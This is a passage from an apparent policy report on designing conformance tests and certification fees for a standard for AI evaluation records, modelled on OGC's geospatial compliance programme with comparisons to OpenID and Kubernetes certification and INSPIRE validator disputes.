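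| Instance-level data | /req/items/complete: write one line for each item | 100 lines, 83 of them correct |
| Instance-level data | /req/items/hash: write a hash of each question and reference answer | The 100 hashes stored with the test data |
| Restricted disclosure | /req/restricted/marker: replace withheld text with a reason and an audience | A complete marker for every withheld prompt |
| Restricted disclosure | /req/restricted/leak: keep withheld text out of the public file | No trace of it anywhere |

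The interval is the hardest line to get right because several accepted ways to calculate a 95% interval for a proportion give different answers. Here p is the score, n is the number of items and z is 1.96, the usual value for 95%.

| Method | Formula | Result for 83 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n) | 0.7445 to 0.8911 |
| Normal approximation | p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) | 0.7564 to 0.9036 |

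Rounded to two places, the intervals are 0.74 to 0.89 and 0.76 to 0.90. If the standard asked only for "a 95% interval", two exporters could calculate correctly and still report different intervals, and a tester couldn't fail either. A reader might also conclude that the two evaluators had different data. In ModSpec terms, the method is a parameter. The standard could allow both methods as long as the record names the one used and the certificate states which one the tester checked.

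The test also needs a tolerance. Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n in the normal approximation, which gives 0.7560 to 0.9040. Using a more exact value of z changes the result only in the sixth decimal place. With a tolerance of 0.0001, software using the more exact z would pass and software dividing by n − 1 would fail, so the drafters would have to decide whether they wanted the latter to fail.

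More test data would expose other problems. With 99 correct answers out of 100, the normal approximation gives an interval from 0.9705 to 1.0095, but no model can score more than 1. The drafters might ban the method, or require exporters to cut the interval off at the end of the scale. They would probably not notice the problem until someone tried to write the test, which supports Heazel's point.

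A requirement to "write the accuracy" is also ambiguous when the harness can't score an item. Suppose the run has 83 correct answers, 16 wrong ones and one unscored item. The accuracy is 0.838 if the exporter leaves out the unscored item and 0.83 if it counts it as wrong. Every Eval Ever's converter for lm-eval-harness records a missing score as zero. In this example, /req/core/count refers to scored items, so the exporter should write 0.838 with a count of 99. The instance-level class would need a further requirement to label the remaining item as unscored.

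The class for restricted disclosure would let evaluators withhold the prompt. If the instance-level class required every line to contain the prompt, the restricted class would redefine a class it depends on, which the ModSpec forbids. The drafters would have to write the instance-level class from the start to require either the prompt or a marker in its place. The restricted class could then specify what goes in the marker.

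To check for leaks, the tester could put a rare phrase in every withheld prompt and search the public file for it. Models often repeat part of the question in their answers, so at least one recorded answer should contain the phrase too. An exporter that removed the prompts but left the answers unchanged would then fail. The search would miss a phrase that the exporter had translated or compressed.

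Strictly, the ModSpec would require nine classes rather than three, because files, exporters and importers are different kinds of product, and each kind needs a separate class for each of the three subjects. A company could then certify an exporter for core results and instance-level data without having built an importer.

### Why the tests need recorded runs

A tester can check for exactly 83 correct answers only if the answers never change. Model outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero. Suppose that a model had an independent 83% chance of answering each question correctly. It would get exactly 83 out of 100 in only about 11% of runs. A test that called the model afresh and expected 0.83 would therefore reject a perfectly good exporter about nine times out of ten. (Real models tend to get the same easy questions right each time, so their scores usually vary less than this.)

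The tester could accept a range of scores, but an exporter that lost two or three items would then often pass. It is much better to record one run, check it by hand and use it for every product.

For a converter, the recording can be a log file. The test suite would include logs of the same run in HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect formats, and the three converters should produce records that match except for the harness and other details that really differ. If the records don't match, at least one converter has inferred a value incorrectly.

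A harness that writes the shared format itself has no log to convert, so testing it requires a stand-in for the model, which would work much like the echo process. The stand-in is a small program that accepts requests like an ordinary model API but returns stored answers. Because each harness words its prompts differently, the stand-in can't choose an answer by matching the whole prompt. Each question could contain a short code, such as "item 042", that identifies the answer to return.

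Stored answers should be easy to score, such as a single letter, so that the test checks only whether the harness reports its scores properly, not whether it scores answers well. The stand-in could have a separate set of answers that are hard to score, including one that starts with a line break, like those that gave Pythia-6.9B its false zero. It is debatable whether certification should include these, since scoring rules are a much bigger subject than a file format.

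One recording isn't enough, because if 0.83 were the only expected score, a careless or dishonest programmer could write an exporter that always produced it. A second recording with 47 correct answers out of 60 would expose this. It would also raise the question of rounding, since the exact score is 0.78333, with the 3 repeating. If an exporter wrote 0.78, readers could still recover the count, because no other number of correct answers out of 60 rounds to 0.78. With 600 items they couldn't, because every count from 466 to 470 rounds to 0.78. The drafters could require four decimal places or ask for the number of correct answers as well.

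### Faulty files, importers and round trips

So far the tests concern exporters. An importer needs files to read, and some of them should be wrong.

The first faulty file is the same record with a score of 83 instead of 0.83, with the scale still given as 0 to 1. The importer should reject it and name the faulty field. Dividing by 100 would be a guess, because in a file with 200 items, 83 could be a percentage or a number of correct answers, so the true score could be 0.83 or 0.415.

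The importer must also read good files correctly. This is harder to observe because an importer may only draw a chart. The standard could require every importer to have a command that prints the values it read. For the original record, the tester would expect a score of 0.83, 100 items, the right scale and direction, and the interval with its method.

Next, the tester could supply two records on a measure of toxic output, with scores of 0.31 and 0.20, and ask which model did better. An importer that ignores the direction field will wrongly pick the model that scored 0.31. A third test could use two files in which the same item numbers refer to different questions, as in the Entity-Matching case. The importer passes if it compares the hashes and refuses to match the items.

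In a round-trip test, a product's importer reads a record, its exporter writes the record out again, and the tester compares the two files. The tester should compare values rather than exact characters, because field order doesn't matter and 0.83 equals 0.830. Round trips are good at finding lost information. For example, a product might keep the interval but drop the name of the method because its database has no column for it.

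However, a product can pass a round-trip test with two errors that cancel out. Suppose its importer divides every score by 100 and its exporter multiplies every score by 100. A score of 0.83 would become 0.0083 on import and return to 0.83 on export. The exported file would be correct, but a chart drawn from the imported values would show a model that answered fewer than 1% of questions correctly. The command that prints the imported values would reveal the error.

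The best evidence comes from pairing different companies' products, which tests interoperability directly. If three companies each have a product with an exporter and an importer, there are nine possible pairs, and six of them combine different companies' products. These six can reveal an ambiguity in the standard that each company has resolved in its own way.

### Checking a file and checking the software

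Every Eval Ever already has a validator that checks records against its schema. The validator is useful and takes little effort to run, and anyone can use it on any file without knowing where the file came from. But it checks less than the tests above do. The table shows which faults each kind of check would detect in the example.

| Fault | Schema alone | Schema plus rules that compare fields | Known input and expected output |
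|---|---|---|---|
| The number of items is missing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The score is 83 on a scale from 0 to 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The exporter loses a correct item and writes 82 of 99 | No | No | Yes |
| The importer treats a low toxicity score as bad | No | No | Yes |
| The evaluator ran the wrong benchmark | No | No | No |

The second row depends on a limitation of JSON Schema, a common language for describing JSON files. A schema can require a score to lie between 0 and 1, but it has no standard way to compare the score with a maximum given elsewhere in the file. Every Eval Ever covers measures with different scales, so one fixed maximum wouldn't work. A few lines of ordinary code can make the comparison, and a standard should include a requirement, with its own identifier, that the score not exceed the stated maximum.

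The third row is the most important. A record with 82 correct answers out of 99, a score of 0.828 and a matching interval looks complete and consistent, so the tester can detect the missing item only by knowing that the exporter received 100.

Validation is still useful because it covers records that product tests can't. A product test shows how one version of an exporter handled a few recorded runs in a laboratory. The validator can check every record evaluators produce afterwards, including records from uncertified software.

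The last row concerns the soundness of an evaluation. A certified exporter will faithfully record the results of the wrong benchmark.

### Extension fields

Organisations will want to record data that the standard doesn't cover. In the Every Eval Ever schema, such data has to go in the field for additional details, as Drupal's developers found when they adopted the schema.

Closing the top level of the record to unknown fields probably doesn't breach the ModSpec's rule against restricting extensions, because the schema still permits extensions and only determines where they go. A closed top level also means the validator can reject a file with a misspelled field name, such as "evaluaton_results", which would pass in an open slot.

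Drupal plans a separate adapter, or exporter, for each of several AI modules, and each adapter must come with one sample file. The work is finished only when a single browsing tool can read the results of all the modules without module-specific rules. That last condition is effectively a demanding importer test. The sample files are less useful as a specification, because Drupal decided that it needed no schema of its own. If one module stored its version number as text and another as a number, both files could be valid and the browsing tool might still fail on one of them.

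The plan also shows why field names borrowed from another standard need a date. One Drupal module already produces monitoring data under its own field names, and the developers want to switch to OpenTelemetry's. Their list includes "gen_ai.system", which OpenTelemetry had already replaced.

In the invented standard, three rules would cover most extensions. Each field would start with its owner's name, as in "drupal:module", so that two organisations couldn't use the same name for different things. An importer would ignore fields it didn't recognise but keep them when it wrote the record out again. No extension could change the meaning of a core field.

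The first two rules are easy to test. The tester adds "drupal:module" to the record of 83 correct answers and runs it through an importer with no support for Drupal. The importer should still read 0.83 and 100 items, and it should keep the new field when it exports the record again.

The third rule is harder to enforce. Suppose an evaluator adds the field "attempts" with a value of 5, because the model had five tries at each question and the harness kept the best one. The score is still 0.83, but software that ignores the new field will compare it with single-try scores as if they meant the same thing. One remedy is to flag extensions that importing software must understand. An importer that found an unknown field with this flag would have to warn the user or refuse the file, and a tester could check that it did.

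An evaluator could still forget the flag, so a field that affects many scores shouldn't remain an extension for long. If several organisations were recording the number of attempts, the working group could define the field in a new requirements class that depends on the core. Existing exporters would keep their certificates, and buyers who cared about repeated attempts could ask for the new class.

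## Certifying products and paying for the tests

A test suite is software and can contain mistakes, so OGC needs rules for approving tests as well as products. Hobona's *Compliance Testing Program Policies & Procedures* (document 08-134r11, February 2022) contains both sets of rules and the price of the compliance mark.

### How a test suite becomes official

OGC's members, its staff and contractors under its direction may write a test suite. They must either give OGC ownership of the suite or license OGC to copy, change and distribute it free of charge. Otherwise a member could write the only tests for a standard and later refuse to let anyone correct them.

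A new test suite starts in beta on a separate website. Before OGC can release the tests for a conformance class, at least three implementations have to pass them. If only one or two have passed after more than six months in beta, the CITE subcommittee, a group of members that guides the testing programme, can consider an exception. According to OGC's *Your Compliance Roadmap to Trusted Standards*, the subcommittee reviews each suite, and if it recommends release, the Technical Committee takes the final vote.

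Waiting for three passes protects vendors from tests that contradict the standard. If three products from different teams pass, a fourth that fails is probably at fault. But the rule doesn't require the products to come from different makers, so three built on the same library could all pass a test that has the same error as the library.

Passes also reveal little about whether a suite catches faults, because even a suite that approved every product would get its three passes. An AI programme could guard against this by keeping a few deliberately broken exporters, such as one that loses an item, and releasing the suite only if it rejects all of them.

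The first three products to pass every test during a suite's beta help OGC debug the suite. In return, OGC waives their fee for the mark in that licence year.

Small corrections to an official suite are quicker. The compliance coordinator, an OGC staff member, reviews them and shows them to members for at least five business days. A revision that changes more than 20% of the executable tests (more than ten in a suite of 50) counts as major and has to go through the whole process again.

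The number of tests changed is a crude measure of how significant a revision is. In the invented standard for evaluation records, loosening the tolerance for the confidence interval from 0.0001 to 0.001 would alter only one test, but exporters that divide by n − 1 would start to pass. OGC's coordinator can declare a small revision major. An AI programme would need the same discretion, perhaps with a rule that any change to a tolerance counts as major.

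### From a pass to a certificate

To apply for certification, a vendor normally runs the official suite on OGC's website and submits the result with a signed statement that the product complies. OGC's staff review the result. The only criterion is that the product passes every test in the package, though the vendor can leave out an optional conformance class.

Vendors may ask to adapt a test suite to their product. OGC's staff check that the adapted tests keep their original purpose, and the adapted suite becomes part of the test report. An AI developer with an unusual login system for evaluators might need such an adaptation. But OGC's public register lists only the product, its version, the standard and the conformance classes, and OGC's policy guarantees access to the testing records only to the organisation that took the test. An AI certification programme should publish the full report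 so that outsiders can tell when a developer has passed an altered test.

Each new version of a product has to go through the procedure again, though bug-fix releases apparently share a certificate. GeoServer's team planned to test version 2.27.1, but OGC's list has an entry for "GeoServer 2.27", which would also cover later releases in that series. The team had reached 2.27.7 by autumn 2026.

A vendor can renew an ordinary certificate by paying the annual fee, without a new test. The rules are stricter for a reference implementation, which has to be free and publicly available so that others can compare their products against it. OGC waives the fee for the first two reference implementations of each conformance class if they pass the tests again each year. Any that OGC doesn't host should also be online 99% of the time.

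Products whose vendors pay therefore face fewer checks than those whose vendors don't. A vendor could keep the mark for years on an old version that would fail the current test suite. This may be tolerable for a map server whose code hasn't changed. But a developer's evaluation interface can change every week without a new version number, so an AI programme should require a fresh test at every renewal.

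### Complaints about a certified product

Anyone who finds a problem with a certified product can write to OGC. The coordinator logs the complaint, tries to clarify the matter and tells the complainant the outcome. If the complainant disagrees, the coordinator passes the case to the CITE subcommittee with a recommendation. If the dispute is about what the standard means, the standard's working group decides. If that group has disbanded, the chair of the Technical Committee can recall its last members.

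The procedure has no deadlines and no set penalty for a product that turns out to be faulty, although OGC can withdraw the mark if it thinks buyers may be confused. It also gives the first decision to the person who coordinated the certification.

An AI programme would need stricter rules. Suppose an evaluator reports that a developer's certified interface returns the wrong model version. The subcommittee could include that developer and several of its rivals, so members with a stake in the outcome should step aside. The complaint would also need an answer before the evaluator's access ends, and for some tests access has lasted a week.

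### Who pays for what

Certification costs more than the fee vendors pay for the compliance mark. Somebody also has to write and maintain the test suite and make the product pass.

Much of the writing took place in testbeds, projects in which sponsors and technology companies build prototypes together. OGC (2007) announced that Northrop Grumman, a US defence contractor, had developed the TEAM Engine in one testbed, and that other members had contributed test suites and reference implementations through it. OGC adopted suites for six specifications, including the Web Map Service.

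Later testbeds continued this work. GeoConnexion's *OGC Calls for Participation in Major Innovation Testbed* lists the European Space Agency, the US Geological Survey, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Airbus among the sponsors that supplied requirements and shared the costs of Testbed 13. Testbed 14, whose sponsors included NASA, had a section devoted to compliance, according to GeoConnexion. OGC reports that participants in Testbed 17 wrote test scripts for OGC API - Processes.

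These agencies publish, buy and rely on geospatial data, so in a broad sense they use the standards. But they shared these costs whether or not they had a product to certify, and a vendor that applied later benefited from tests it hadn't paid for.

OGC contracts out much of the maintenance. It invited bids for this work in 2021 and again in 2025, with its *ITT for the Provision of Software Engineering Management Services*. In the 2025 tender, OGC asked for answers to technical questions in less than a day, a new beta release every month and two official releases a year. 52°North's *Issue Management and Feature Development for OGC's TEAM Engine* describes such contract work. In 2025 the German company upgraded all the suites for version 6 of the engine.

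No known public accounts show whether the fees for the mark cover these contracts. OGC also has income from dues and sponsored projects, so members that have never certified anything may be paying part of the cost.

A product's own developers do the work of making it pass. In *Updating CITE tests*, one GeoServer contributor describes spending a few days just getting a feel for the tests. Another found the TEAM Engine "really quite difficult" to set up locally and sent OGC fixes for some of the tests. The team later found a single command that starts a working copy. If a developer's time is worth $500 a day, three days cost as much as ten of GeoServer's $150 certificates.

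The premise is about half right. Vendors pay for the mark and their own engineering, but much of the shared infrastructure has depended on money from sponsors and members and on volunteers' work.

### The price of the mark

Running the tests is free, and so is registering a product without certification. A vendor pays only to use the mark, each year, for each product version and each standard:

| Vendor's annual revenue | Non-member | Member |
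|---|---|---|
| Under $5 million | $600 | $150 |
| $5 million to under $50 million | $2,400 | $600 |
| $50 million to under $500 million | $7,200 | $1,800 |
| $500 million or more | $25,000 | $6,250 |

These prices took effect in June 2021. An OGC page from 2024 repeats them and adds that if the vendor has a parent company, the parent's revenue determines the fee. The consortium's current page, *How Our Compliance Program Works*, mentions an annual schedule without giving amounts. GeoServer's certificates for 2026 still cost $150 each, so the prices have probably not changed much.

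Members with a vote in the Technical Committee can also choose to cap their total bill at four times the member price of a single certificate, or twice that price for Principal members. A Strategic member pays for one certificate and can certify any number of products. OGC's *Government Membership* shows that the higher tiers still include unlimited packages.

When a vendor adds a product partway through its licence year, it pays only for the remaining months.

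### GeoServer's bill

GeoServer, the open-source map server, regained its certification in 2025 after about ten years without it. Peter Smythe explained the cost in *Payment for CITE certifications*, a message to the project's steering committee. The software could be a free reference implementation for six standards under an agreement between OGC and OSGeo, the foundation that supports GeoServer. OGC had no free places left for six more standards, so GeoServer would have to pay $150 for each, or $900 in total.

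Andrea Aime, one of the developers, objected that the project might have to pay $900 twice a year, once for each main release. Aime valued the tests because they let the team make deeper changes without fear of breaking compatibility, but the tests were free. The team considered paying only for the latest versions of the most important standards and publishing its own test results for the rest. Aime also doubted that the GeoPackage test was thorough enough to justify paying $150.

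The committee approved the $900, for one round only, after a first motion stalled over a request for clarification. Smythe (2025), in *Motion*, then reported that the bill had risen to $1,050. GeoServer had passed two parts of OGC API - Features, and OGC charges for each part because it publishes them as separate documents. Aime listed several more parts OGC was planning and predicted that certification would become "an expensive business".

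*OGC Compliance Renewal Notification* (Tzotsos, 2026) reproduces the final list of certificates, which differs slightly from the original plan. GeoPackage became a free reference listing, while the Web Map Tile Service, a standard for maps cut into small squares, appears as an ordinary certificate. That leaves seven paid standards, which matches the $1,050 bill.

GeoServer paid $525, half the original charge, because OGC shortened the first licence to fit the existing renewal date. The certificates are dated 10 July 2025 and ran until 9 January 2026.

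A full year costs about $1,000, and GeoServer's *CITE 2026 Sponsorship* appealed for sponsors to cover it. According to *CITE 2026 Sponsorship Opportunity*, the software companies Gaia3D and GeoCat supplied the money. AfriGIS set up the public reference services, OSGeo hosted them, and GeoSolutions and Camptocamp got the tests to pass and automated them. Angelos Tzotsos, OSGeo's president, reported that the renewal application was complete on 8 January, one day before the old certificates expired.

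The sums are tiny, but arranging to pay them took a debate, two motions, negotiations with OGC and a public appeal. A small AI evaluator might well decide that the mark isn't worth the paperwork, whatever the price. It could run the free tests and publish the results, as GeoServer's developers considered doing, and a technically minded reader would learn just as much. The mark is worth paying for mainly when customers insist on it or can't read a test report.

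Charging by document also gives drafters a reason to write longer standards. One participant in GeoServer's discussion of the certification fees suggested telling OGC's standards groups to make standards "in larger bites". But the ModSpec encourages small, separate requirements classes. An AI standard could keep the small classes and avoid extra fees by putting them all in one document. GeoServer's certificate for Web Feature Service 2.0 covers several classes for a single fee.

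### OGC's prices applied to AI

Suppose an AI programme copied OGC's price list and had three standards, for evaluation records, evaluation interfaces and audit logs. A non-member developer with more than $500 million in revenue would pay 3 × $25,000, or $75,000 a year, to license one version of its software for all three. A small non-member evaluator would pay 3 × $600, or $1,800. If a large company bought that evaluator, the rule about parent companies would raise its bill to $75,000 too.

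Frequent releases multiply the cost. Suppose that the developer brings out a new version every month, certifies each one and keeps them all licensed. It pays for twelve months of the first version, eleven months of the second and so on, down to one month of the last:

(12 + 11 + 10 + … + 1) ÷ 12 = 6.5

The first year therefore costs 6.5 × $75,000, or $487,500. In the second year the developer would owe $900,000 to keep the first twelve versions and another $487,500 for the new ones, almost $1.4 million in all. Retiring versions early wouldn't reduce the first year's bill, since OGC's policy doesn't provide for refunds.

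A sensible developer would join the OGC instead. The table includes annual dues of $5,000 for Explorer membership or $12,000 for Catalyst membership, taken from the pre-2026 price list.

| Status of the large developer | One version, three standards | Monthly versions, first year |
|---|---|---|
| Non-member | $75,000 | $487,500 |
| Explorer member | $23,750 | $126,875 |
| Catalyst member, using the cap where it helps | $30,750 | $37,000 |

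A developer with monthly releases would cut its bill by 92% by joining at Catalyst level. Even a small non-profit evaluator would save a little, paying $1,566 in total for Explorer dues ($1,116) and three certificates ($150 each).

So OGC's non-member prices mostly serve to encourage membership. An AI body might welcome that effect on developers, because it needs them in the working groups. But some evaluators might want to stay outside an organisation whose members they test, and they shouldn't have to pay four times as much for the same certificate.

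### Exporter, harness or model?

The amount a developer pays depends heavily on what counts as the product. The next table uses the non-member prices for three standards and assumes, for illustration, that an exporter is released once a year, a harness once a quarter and models once a month.

| What the programme certifies | Versions in the first year | Large developer | Small evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
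| Exporter | 1 | $75,000 | $1,800 |
| Harness | 4 | $187,500 | $4,500 |
| Each model | 12 | $487,500 | $11,700 |

Certifying each model would be the most expensive choice and the least informative. The tests for the invented standard replace the model with a stand-in that returns stored answers, so certificates for twelve models would record the same test twelve times under different names. Buyers would also be likely to read a model's certificate as a statement about the model, even though the tests don't involve it.

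The case for certifying whole harnesses is stronger, because evaluators install a harness and don't usually think about its exporter. But a harness changes for many reasons unrelated to the shared format. Adding a benchmark, for example, should not change how its records look. A fee for every release would punish maintainers for improving their software, and an open-source project might certify one version and never update the certificate.

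An exporter is the best unit to certify because it is a small component with a clear job. However, a change in the harness can break an exporter that hasn't changed. If a new version of lm-eval-harness stored the model's name in a different place, for example, the exporter could start writing the wrong name. The certificate should therefore list the harness versions the tester used, and the harness's maintainers should run the free suite automatically before every release, as GeoServer's developers now do.

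The evaluation interface needs similar treatment. The product is the service through which evaluators reach the developer's models, and one service may offer dozens. A new model can change how the service behaves, for instance if the model ignores the temperature setting and the service fails to report this. The developer should rerun the tests and publish the result whenever it adds a model, but it shouldn't need a new licence.

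The simplest rule would be to charge an annual fee for each product line and require a free retest of every version that carries the mark. The developer in the example would then pay $75,000 as a non-member, or $18,750 plus dues as a member, no matter how often it released new models.

### OpenID's fees

OpenID Connect is a standard for logging in to one service with an account from another, such as Google. The OpenID Foundation launched its certification programme in 2015 and subsidised it at first. The foundation's *OpenID Certification Program Expansion and Fee Update* (2019) reported that 78 implementations that provide logins and 25 that accept them had earned certificates by the end of 2018. The board then decided that the programme should pay for itself, and set a fee of $500 for members and $2,500 for non-members.

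The fees have since gone up. The OpenID Foundation's *Self-Certification Fee Schedule* now lists $700 for members and $3,500 for non-members. Certification for FAPI, a more secure set of rules used in banking, costs members $1,000 and non-members $5,000.

A company pays for each new deployment, and the fee schedule lists no renewal fee. One payment for OpenID Connect covers all the profiles (roughly OpenID's equivalent of conformance classes) that the company adds in the same calendar year. Drafters can therefore split a standard into small profiles without increasing companies' fees. But the OpenID Foundation's *What is Self-Certification* says that a service at a different network address counts as a new deployment and needs another fee.

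The OpenID Foundation keeps its costs down by having applicants run the official test suite and certify their own results. An applicant that certifies a false result may be liable under laws against deceptive business practices. Members can certify for free while a new profile is in its pilot phase, because they are helping the foundation test the suite. The foundation's *Open-Source Project Certification Policy* lets open-source projects ask for a fee waiver.

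OpenID's price doesn't depend on revenue. If an AI programme charged OpenID's non-member fee for each of three standards, the large developer and the small evaluator would both pay $10,500. For the evaluator, that is almost six times the OGC price.

### Kubernetes and membership dues

Kubernetes is open-source software for running applications across many computers. Dozens of companies sell their own versions of it, and customers want to be able to switch between them. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation, runs a conformance programme for these products. CNCF's *Certified Kubernetes Software Conformance* counts more than 90 certified offerings.

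CNCF members and all non-profit organisations pay nothing for certification. According to a 2019 copy of CNCF's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a commercial non-member paid the same as it would have paid to join, so a company saved nothing by staying out. Under the current terms, such companies have to enquire about the fee.

The money comes from dues, which are much higher than those of OGC's lower tiers. CNCF's *Membership Benefits* lists $500 for non-profits, $100,000 for Gold members and $350,000 for Platinum members. Gold and Platinum members must also join the Linux Foundation. Companies can choose a cheaper Silver tier, and a presentation by CNCF (2024) put its dues at $70,000 for the largest companies that use the software without selling it. These dues pay for much more than conformance tests, so the cost of the tests can't be worked out from them.

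The programme is also stricter than OGC about openness. Companies test their own products and submit the results, which CNCF publishes once the company uses the mark. Vendors may not stop customers from running the same tests on the products they bought. If a product fails a customer's test, the vendor has 30 days after a written notice to fix the fault and pass again, or it loses the mark.

Certificates also expire. A vendor can use the mark for a given version of Kubernetes until 12 months after that version's release or nine months after the next version's release, whichever is later. To keep the mark on an old version for longer, the vendor must keep certifying new versions. This forces products to keep up with the standard, which OGC's annual payment doesn't do.

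An AI programme could adopt the 30-day limit and the right to rerun tests almost unchanged. But outsiders can't rerun tests on a private interface that only a few evaluators can reach, so its access agreement would have to let those evaluators run the suite and publish any failures.

CNCF has already started a related programme that certifies that a Kubernetes platform can run AI workloads, though it does not cover how evaluators test a model. Vendors began by assessing themselves. In March, CNCF (2026) announced a move to automated tests, intended to prove that platforms were ready for AI "rather than just labeled as such". Starting with self-assessment let CNCF open the programme before the tests were finished, but for the first months customers had to rely on the vendors' own assessments.

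The table compares what the three funding models would cost in a year if an AI programme with three standards copied each one.

| Model | Large developer, non-member | Small non-profit evaluator, non-member | Effect of frequent releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGC | $75,000 for one version | $1,800 for one version | A further fee for each version |
| OpenID | $10,500 | $10,500, unless an open-source waiver applies | A further fee for each new deployment |
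| Kubernetes | The same as membership dues | Nothing | No further fee |

### A budget for an AI programme

The choice between these models depends on how much money the programme needs. As a rough illustration, assume it employs two engineers to maintain the suites and answer questions, at a total cost of $400,000 a year.

Six large developers with three certificates each would pay $450,000 at OGC's non-member prices, enough to cover the programme's full cost. If all six joined at Catalyst level, they would pay $112,500 for certificates and $72,000 in dues, leaving the programme $215,500 short. The programme would therefore balance its budget only if the biggest developers refused to join, which no standards body would want.

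Small evaluators couldn't fill the gap. The programme would need about 120 of them paying $1,800 each, and there may not be that many with an exporter or importer to certify. OpenID's board ended its subsidy after about four years, by which time OpenID had certified more than 100 implementations, with Google and Microsoft among the first companies. An AI programme should expect to need outside money for at least that long.

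The Kubernetes model fits best. Six developers paying dues of $70,000 each would bring in $420,000, and the programme could then certify members and non-profits for free. This would remove any financial reason for evaluators to avoid a retest or for developers to avoid certifying a new release. For commercial non-members, an annual fee for each product line, scaled by revenue as at OGC, would be fairer than the full price of membership.

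Dues would come too late to pay for the first suites, because few companies will join a programme that has no tests. OGC's experience suggests seeking sponsors among organisations that need the results. Here these might be the European Commission, which now has the power to evaluate general-purpose models, and public institutes such as UK AISI. They could first pay a contractor to write the suite for evaluation records, because it can be tested on existing harnesses and converters.

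If six developers supply nearly all the money, each of them can threaten to leave when its product fails. CNCF asks its Platinum members to commit for at least three years, and an AI programme could ask the same of its largest contributors. OGC lets Strategic members direct part of their dues to projects they choose, which the AI programme should not allow, at least for the test suites. Under OGC's policy, the same small team reviews test results and sends invoices, and the AI programme should separate those jobs.

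## Judging what a pass proves

A buyer who sees a compliance mark wants to know whether the product will work with the software they already have. The geospatial evidence on this is limited, and much of it comes from people whose software had just failed a test.

### Faulty services that people used anyway

In 2014 the US Geological Survey (USGS) wanted to know whether its public data services, which were getting more than a million hits a day, followed OGC's standards and met users' needs. OGC's *USGS Interoperability Assessment* explains that OGC ran its test suites on the services, sent recommendations to the operators and studied how well outside organisations could use the data.

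OGC (2015) found that many of the services were usable but not fully compliant. Some of the problems came from the tests. For older standards such as version 1.1 of the Web Feature Service, conformance classes were missing, and the standard, the abstract tests and the executable tests did not match well. OGC counted 239 implementations of that version and only 39 of version 2.0, so it recommended repairing the old tests rather than telling everyone to upgrade.

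Many of the users' problems were ones that conformance tests rarely detect. Staff at the US Fish and Wildlife Service connected to a map of river catchments but got no data for North Carolina, and they couldn't tell whether no data existed or the service was broken. Some services had data layers with names like "cg34", which pass a test as easily as "BirdHabitat". Other users stopped using a service after its operator changed it without telling them.

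The study has limits. Participants had answered a public call, according to OGC's *USGS IA Exercise* (2014), so they were probably more interested in the services than the average user. OGC acknowledged that it had limited resources for the tests and mainly wanted to help the operators improve. Its conclusions don't compare how well compliant and non-compliant services worked for the same people, so they don't show how much a pass improves a buyer's chances of getting a service that works well. OGC also tested services that were already running, where a fault may come from the way an operator set up the software rather than from the software itself.

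Because the failures varied so much in importance, OGC suggested sorting them into categories such as "blocker, critical, minor". For an exporter of AI evaluation records, a file that no importer can open would be a blocker, a lost test item would be critical, and a missing time zone might be minor. But a missing time zone could be critical in an audit log if two parties disagree about the order of events. Vendors would also lobby to have their failures graded as minor. It seems best to keep OGC's rule that a certified product passes every test, and to use the grades in reports on products that failed.

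### The missing "service" parameter

INSPIRE, the EU's programme for sharing public bodies' geographic data, has its own validator. In an online discussion, users complained that map servers with OGC certificates were failing it. One was Carmenta Server 4.6, which OGC listed as compliant. Someone at Sweden's mapping agency wrote that Sweden used only four server products and that all four had such problems.

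The dispute was about a single parameter. One web address can host several kinds of service, so a request for a server's capabilities (a description of what it offers) must include a parameter such as "service=WMS" to specify the service. INSPIRE's validator omits the parameter and checks that the server returns an error. Many servers instead fill in a likely value and respond anyway, which is convenient but can return the wrong service's description.

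OGC's *Abstract Test Suite for WMS 1.3.0*, which covers the Web Map Service, has no capabilities test for a request that omits the parameter. OGC's *Class SimpleCapabilitiesTests*, part of the suite for Web Feature Service 2.0, requires an error with status code 400 for such a request. A server could therefore make the same mistake in both services and fail only one of the suites.

One participant argued that the two validators were incompatible, because a server that returned an error for a missing "service" parameter would fail a very large number of OGC's map tests. OGC's rules only partly support this. According to OGC, a server must accept map requests without the parameter to be certified. Lechner points out in *SERVICE parameter is NOT mandatory @ GetMap on WMS 1.3.0* that the standard makes the parameter mandatory only in capabilities requests. In principle, then, a server can satisfy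 both validators by requiring the parameter in capabilities requests but not in map requests. QGIS's server had required it for maps too, and its developers corrected that.

The same participant had a stronger practical objection, which was that a stricter server would stop working with some existing client programs that leave the parameter out because nobody has ever enforced it. MapServer's developers seem to have found a compromise. *INSPIRE compliance* (Schorr, 2025) records a change that adds a compliance mode and an error for a missing or invalid "service" parameter.

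A defender of the validator agreed that it was stricter than OGC's and suggested that OGC could add the missing test to a later release. The defender also explained that INSPIRE couldn't simply use OGC's suite because a server has to load OGC's test data first. OGC describes this data as a map of a fictional place called Blue Lake, and a government's live map service has no reason to contain it. OGC's certificate is therefore evidence about a product loaded with test data, not about the live public services that INSPIRE checks.

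A related complaint shows how hard it can be to tell whether the validator or the service is at fault. In *ViewService GetMap at59-getmap-exceptions expects status code 400* (lgoltz), a user argued that the validator was too strict about the status code of error messages. The maintainers first agreed to accept more codes, but after further investigation they concluded that the fault was in the service, whose error message did not follow the required schema.

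A single product can also fail for several different reasons. In July 2021 a user of MapServer asked GDI-DE, Germany's spatial data infrastructure, about three INSPIRE errors, and a specialist gave three different explanations:

- For an invalid value of the "transparent" parameter, INSPIRE's demand went beyond OGC's standard, which makes the parameter optional.
- For a missing "styles" parameter, MapServer really was faulty, and its developers planned a correction for version 8.0.
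- For a missing "service" parameter, MapServer was more tolerant than INSPIRE allowed, and the specialist had got round this with a handmade error page.

Test suites also improve over time, so an older certificate may prove less than a newer one. The May 2021 release notes in OGC's *Conformance Test Suite* include an entry about map requests not being tested for the mandatory "version" parameter. That August, *Unable to pass INSPIRE validation* (pietro.dorio, 2021) reported that GeoServer failed INSPIRE's test of this parameter, even in its strict OGC mode, because it filled in version 1.3.0 by itself. GeoServer had no current OGC certificate at the time, but any product that passed OGC's suite before the test was added could have had the same fault.

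### Certified on the strength of one file

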